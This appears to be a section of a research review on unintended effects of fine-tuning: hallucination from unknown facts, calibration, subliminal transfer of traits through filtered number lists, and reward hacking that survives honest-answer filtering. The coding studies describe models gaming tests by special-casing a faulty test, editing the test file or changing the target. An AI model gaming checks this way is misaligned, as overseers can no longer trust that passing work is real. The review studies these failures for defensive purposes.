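Gekhman and colleagues raised this concern in 2024 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that models gave more false answers as the share of unknown facts in the training set rose. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and cites work that extended the finding from short questions to long answers and to individual claims in instruction data.

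In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a form that separates learning from forgetting. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts held out of training.

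| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Short training therefore limits the drop, and giving unknown facts extra weight would probably make it happen sooner.

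Self-distillation here penalized the model for moving away from the next-token probabilities of a saved copy, which had trained for one epoch on known facts alone. This reduced the loss in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty also helped in training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where accuracy on held-out facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points under standard SFT.

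Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned to guess. They trained it to match invented places to real countries. Some places had city-like names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If answering unknown questions taught the model to guess, both kinds should lower its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million facts, however, the city-like names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, replacing more and more of each name with code reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, and 2.1 for pure codes.

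They explain this as interference between similar facts. Suppose the model represents place $j$ by a vector $k_j$ and answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$. Learning that the new place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old place $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, while a random code has little effect on Milan. The model forgets a fact when the accumulated pushes exceed the lead of the right answer, so facts it holds less firmly should go first.

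These results are strong evidence for interference but a weaker test of guessing. The model had been able to answer all the held-out questions, so the results measure lost knowledge. They don't show whether the model became more willing to answer questions whose answers it never knew. It could also have learned to guess about city-like names but not about codes.

According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Kang et al. (2024, a different group from the one behind *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*) found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If so, training a model on confident answers to questions it doesn't know would teach it to guess, and training it on admissions of ignorance would teach it to abstain. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models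 become overconfident about people they have never seen as soon as they start learning facts about other people. Fine-tuning on facts about new people also quickly damaged older knowledge, and mixing in old facts only partly prevented this.

Evidence on measured calibration supports the opposite conclusion. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes overconfidence after fine-tuning to examples the model already knows, which is consistent with the finding that repeated training on easy tokens sharpens a model's probabilities. If so, putting less weight on easy questions would improve calibration. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding, because training on unknown facts can lower accuracy on other facts even if training on known ones does more to inflate confidence.

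### Calibration under difficulty weighting

Nobody appears to have measured how calibration changes when the only difference between training runs is the weight on hard questions. The closest result comes from *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, where focal loss improved ranking but made the model underconfident. Focal loss weights tokens rather than questions, and the experiment had no correctness filter. The paper also couldn't separate the effect of focal loss on ranking from the effect of training less. A control trained on half the answers reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.742 for focal loss, and with three runs the difference could be due to chance.

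The missing experiment would start with one model and a large pool of its own answers to the MATH training questions, all checked against the answer key. Researchers would draw three training sets from the pool, one by ordinary rejection sampling, one with DART-Math's equal quotas, and one with its quotas proportional to fail rate. The three sets would need equal numbers of answers and equal numbers of tokens. Two more runs would use the ordinary set with loss weights. One would set each question's weight to its fail rate, and the other would shuffle the same weights among the questions, as in Wen and colleagues' control.

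If overconfidence comes from the lack of wrong answers in the training sets, all the sets should produce it, and only adding self-assessment examples should help. If it comes from training on familiar examples, the sets that favour hard questions should produce less of it. Those sets also contain more answers with flawed reasoning, though, which could make the model more confident in its own flawed solutions.

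Researchers would have to report confidence and accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, because the overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the effect of difficulty weighting. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on every question, and it answers 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half correctly. Its average accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, although it is 25 points underconfident on easy questions and 25 points overconfident on hard ones. If weighting then changed its accuracy to 93% and 55% without changing its confidence, both gaps would shrink, but the overall ECE would rise to 0.04.

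## Unwanted behaviour that survives filtering

Some side effects of training on acceptable answers come from patterns that a careful reader could notice in the training data. Models trained on harmless responses to jailbreaks learned to refuse ordinary requests, and a model trained on correct solutions that expressed no doubt got worse at hard problems. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a side effect whose cause a reader would not notice in the data.

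### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every completion that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, which started as the same model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than a control student trained on lists from the model without the owl prompt. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or chains of thought, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

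The finding has been replicated, but the effect varies by trait and model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 number lists and extended the test to actors and politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from 0.06% to about 78%. But lists from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B barely changed on any trait.

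Inspecting the lists one by one would not have exposed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. But a difference too small to see in one list can still be clear across a whole training set. If the prompt raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.3%, a list of ten numbers contains it 0.13 times on average instead of 0.10. Across 10,000 lists, it appears about 1,300 times instead of 1,000, a difference of more than nine standard deviations.

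*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether such frequencies are enough to produce the effect. It used artificial lists in which each number was drawn independently, but with the same frequency as in the teacher's lists. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

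### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, and they offered a mathematical reason. In a simplified version, the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher then takes a small step $\Delta$ away from them. On an input $x$, the two models' outputs now differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters move by

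$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J_x^\top J_x\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle\Delta_S,\Delta\rangle=\eta\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher took a gradient step that increased its preference for owls, imitating the teacher on number lists will also increase the student's preference for owls, or at worst leave it unchanged. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because its derivatives are different.

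The argument covers a single small training step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the owl experiment, however, the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt, and the student trains on sampled text instead of the teacher's full outputs.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that fits the prompted teacher better. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to its internal activations. They found that the owl-style prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. Students acquired almost none of the trait when they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists. Adding the vector to the teacher without the prompt was enough for students to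 acquire the trait.

The account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the animal's vector to Qwen2.5-7B did not change the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences transferred. Models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that explains one model's number lists should explain another's poorly. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made Qwen's lists harder to predict.

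A shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M that shared their random initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was.

| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, points |
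|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But these models are very small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

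### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

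Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on this restriction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at different ranks on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The share of answers mentioning wolves was 8.9% before training, 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For other animals, the share also rose and then fell as rank increased, with peaks at different ranks. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits under full fine-tuning.

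*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the inverted U came from using the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a higher learning rate in this setup. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for 40 epochs.

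LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. The earlier negative results still hold for about 10,000 examples, which is more than many curated SFT sets contain but far fewer than the 590,000 in each DART-Math set.

Feng and colleagues attribute their results to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The best evidence is that penalising large weight changes made a rank-256 student acquire the preference from 10,000 lists, when it had barely done so without the penalty. More data also increased transfer, but this may simply be because more lists reveal the teacher's small shifts in frequency more precisely. Feng and colleagues report each setup at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures are close to the worst case.

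Nief and colleagues also found that the transferred preference often depends on the system prompt. After training with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, a rank-8 student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't show whether more data reduces this dependence. A developer who tests a model under only one system prompt could miss a transferred trait.

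Related effects appear when students are trained on ordinary answers instead of artificial number lists. Feng and colleagues also collected a teacher's answers to everyday instructions, used a judge given a description of the teacher's preference to remove answers showing it, and trained students on the rest. Low-rank students again acquired the preference more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. Later analysis found that people and model judges can often detect faint traces of the preference in such answers, so part of this effect may come from imperfect filtering.

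Abilities, like preferences, can transfer from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports training a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then training a student on 11,000 of the teacher's filtered answers to general instructions. The student became better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than the teacher.

### Honest answers to a prompt that invited cheating

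In August 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner studied how a model games tests in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the faulty case specially. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

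They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. When they left the system prompt in the training examples, training reduced gaming, as expected.

The method resembles the earlier experiments in which a model wrote its reasoning with the answer in view and then trained without it. In each case, the filter checks the answer but does not undo the prompt's other effects. If $c$ is the extra prompt and $a(x,y)$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the training answers follow the distribution

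$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{a(x,y)\,p(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{y'}a(x,y')\,p(y'\mid x,c)}$$

Filtering doesn't change the ratio of probabilities between any two accepted answers. If the prompt makes one kind of accepted answer more common relative to another, the training set keeps that shift in full. This also applies to the owl-loving teacher, whose prompt changes which number lists are common, because the filter accepts any list in the right format.

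In the programming experiment, part of the shift was visible in the reasoning. Half of the kept answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test was wrong.

An example shows how honest answers could then increase gaming. The 28% and the final even split are close to the real figures, and the other numbers are invented.

| Answers | Game the tests | Honest, discuss the tests | Honest, never mention them |
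|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Prompt inviting gaming | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Same, after filtering | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the model games the tests only after discussing them. Under the ordinary prompt, it discusses the tests in 19% of answers and games them in about 53% of those answers. Training raises the share of answers with a discussion to 50%. Even if training also halves the 53% figure, the overall rate of gaming rises from 10% to 13%. For a model that already discusses the tests in every answer, the same training would cut gaming from 53% to 26%.

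Azarbal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's answers to train three other OpenAI models. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed the tests often before this training. In every model, training without the prompt that invited gaming led to more gaming than training with it. The effect on the other models suggests that the readable content of the answers matters, unless those models share a starting point with GPT-4o-mini. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so a hidden signal may have contributed there.

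The training set had only 146 examples, so even a few gamed answers that the filter missed could have affected the result. Azarbal and colleagues found two or three that their model judge had not caught, about 2% of the set, and removed them by hand. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where gaming is unambiguous and can be detected without a judge.

Their most striking comparison is less convincing. They report that training on only honest answers, without the prompt inviting the model to game the tests, caused nearly as much gaming as training on only gamed answers. But the run on gamed answers kept that prompt, so it may have taught the model to game the tests when told to. A fairer comparison is with the run on gamed answers without the prompt, which caused the most gaming. The experiment also lacks a run on the code without the reasoning, which would show how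 much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

### One gamed answer in a hundred

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied models that game a test without being asked to. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the problem, by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that any answer passes. Separate code checks whether the model solved the original problem, so the researchers know exactly how often it cheats.

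Researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by gaming it. After SFT on the full set, models almost never gamed the test. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding any answer that passed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to game the test within 100 steps and eventually did so in 96% of its answers. When trained with GRPO without the SFT stage, the same model had learned to solve the problems without gaming the test.

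Even a little SFT on gamed answers can make the model game the test often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. The training used 32 problems per step, so 100 steps with eight answers per problem would produce 25,600 answers. If the model games the test once in a thousand answers, about 26 of these will be gamed. If it does so once in a million, the chance of even one gamed answer is only 2.5%. On a problem the model can't solve, a gamed answer may also be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

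Models differed widely in how easily they learned to game the test. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did so, even after the same SFT and GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. Larger shares of gamed answers made gaming start sooner in all three models and raised its final rate in two of them.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a model judge looked for answers that copied expected values from the visible tests. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers that passed those tests, the judge flagged 3% before training and 38% after both stages. These rates are approximate because the judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

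These results are evidence that the filter was faulty, not that the trait survives perfect filtering. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the gamed answers before SFT and repeated the GRPO training, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Removing the gamed answers did not prevent gaming in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is that their prompt had pushed the honest answers towards discussing the tests, whereas o4-mini had no such prompt. The models and training methods also differed.

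The experiment is also simpler than most real settings, because the model is allowed to edit the test and the cheating is obvious in a single answer. But the pattern is still a concern for difficulty weighting. The researchers noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so gamed answers are likely to be concentrated among the hard questions, where wrong answers already make up a larger share of what a verifier accepts.

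### Filtering the training data of OLMo 3

The remaining evidence comes from an attempt to remove traits that a model had acquired during ordinary SFT. In 2026, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples from its published SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that increased after this training, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

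They scored every training example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour. Their methods included a model judge, a probe on the model's activations and an estimate based on gradients. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. Refusal was the only behaviour that fell clearly more than it did with random removal.

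Some of the failures are surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest for that behaviour didn't make the model use this wording less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that contained bold type.

The same methods worked much better on harmful data that the researchers had planted. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause a model trained on them to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

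| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge missed 163 risky examples, which made up 2.7% of the remaining data, but the model gave no harmful answers in 800 attempts. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. In Countdown-Code, a smaller share of bad examples also seemed harmless after SFT, and the damage appeared only during reinforcement learning. Rosser and Lee did not train their model further, so their result doesn't rule out a similar outcome.

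They suggest two explanations for the failures on ordinary traits. One is that SFT teaches these traits through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, as in subliminal learning, so removing a quarter of the data would leave most of the signal in place. The other is that the model had already learned the traits as part of an assistant's character, and SFT only made it adopt that character more consistently.

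The second explanation has more support. Before SFT, OLMo 3 had gone through a "mid-training" stage that included instructions, reasoning and an earlier dataset that its SFT data partly derives from. Just starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some traits the two matched. When Rosser and Lee started from a version without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, at least for validating feelings.

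They also found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the traits. This fits both explanations, because the model that wrote the coding answers might have had the same traits and passed them on. Training on coding answers written by people would help separate the two, because if the traits still appeared, a hidden signal from a model could not be the cause.

Refusal also differed in these tests. Training on coding problems alone did not increase it, but adding back the examples that the judge or probe had linked to refusal did. The model seems to have learned refusal from a recognisable group of examples, which is why removing them worked. It is harder to explain why filtering failed to stop the model telling users that their feelings are valid, since the model also seemed to learn this mainly during SFT.

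The scoring may partly explain that failure. In the sample instructions, the judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user, so it may have missed examples that contained the phrase itself. The small scale is another limitation. Rosser and Lee used LoRA and 1% of the SFT data, and their model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. A trait's score could therefore fall only because a retrained model had become a worse assistant.

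### Choosing the writer and the prompt

A model learns little from a hidden signal in its own answers if it trains with the same prompt it used to write them, because training on exact samples of its own output leaves it unchanged on average. The risk arises when the answers come from a model with an extra prompt or different training.

In some rejection-sampling loops, the model that generates the answers differs by design from the model being trained. Zelikman and colleagues restarted training from the original model in each round but sampled the answers from the latest fine-tuned version. Traits transfer best between models that share a starting point, as these two do. Restarting may therefore fail to remove a trait that the sampler picked up in an earlier round, though none of these studies tested this.

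A teacher from another model family weakens the hidden signal, but students can still learn behaviour that is visible in the answers. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen models learned to game tests by training on o4-mini's answers. Changing teachers would also make training less effective if, as Singh and colleagues suspect, a model learns better from text close to what it would have written itself.

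The prompt is easier to control, and the safest choice is to sample answers under the same prompt that training will use. If a model needs hints or special instructions to answer hard questions, the developer can filter the reasoning as well as the result, or leave the instructions in the training examples. Azarbal and colleagues found that leaving them in reduced gaming. Khalifa and colleagues tried a related method during GRPO, in which they told the model to game the test during training and then removed that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated gaming once the instruction was gone, but honest performance suffered early in training and only partly recovered.

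If a verifier rejects 28% of a model's answers for gaming, the reasoning in the other 72% deserves a closer look, because the same model produced them under the same prompt. A developer can also copy Cloud and colleagues' control by training a second student on equally many accepted answers that the same model produced without the special prompt or extra training. The two students should be compared after both have gone through the planned reinforcement learning, because the gaming in Countdown-Code was almost invisible until that stage.
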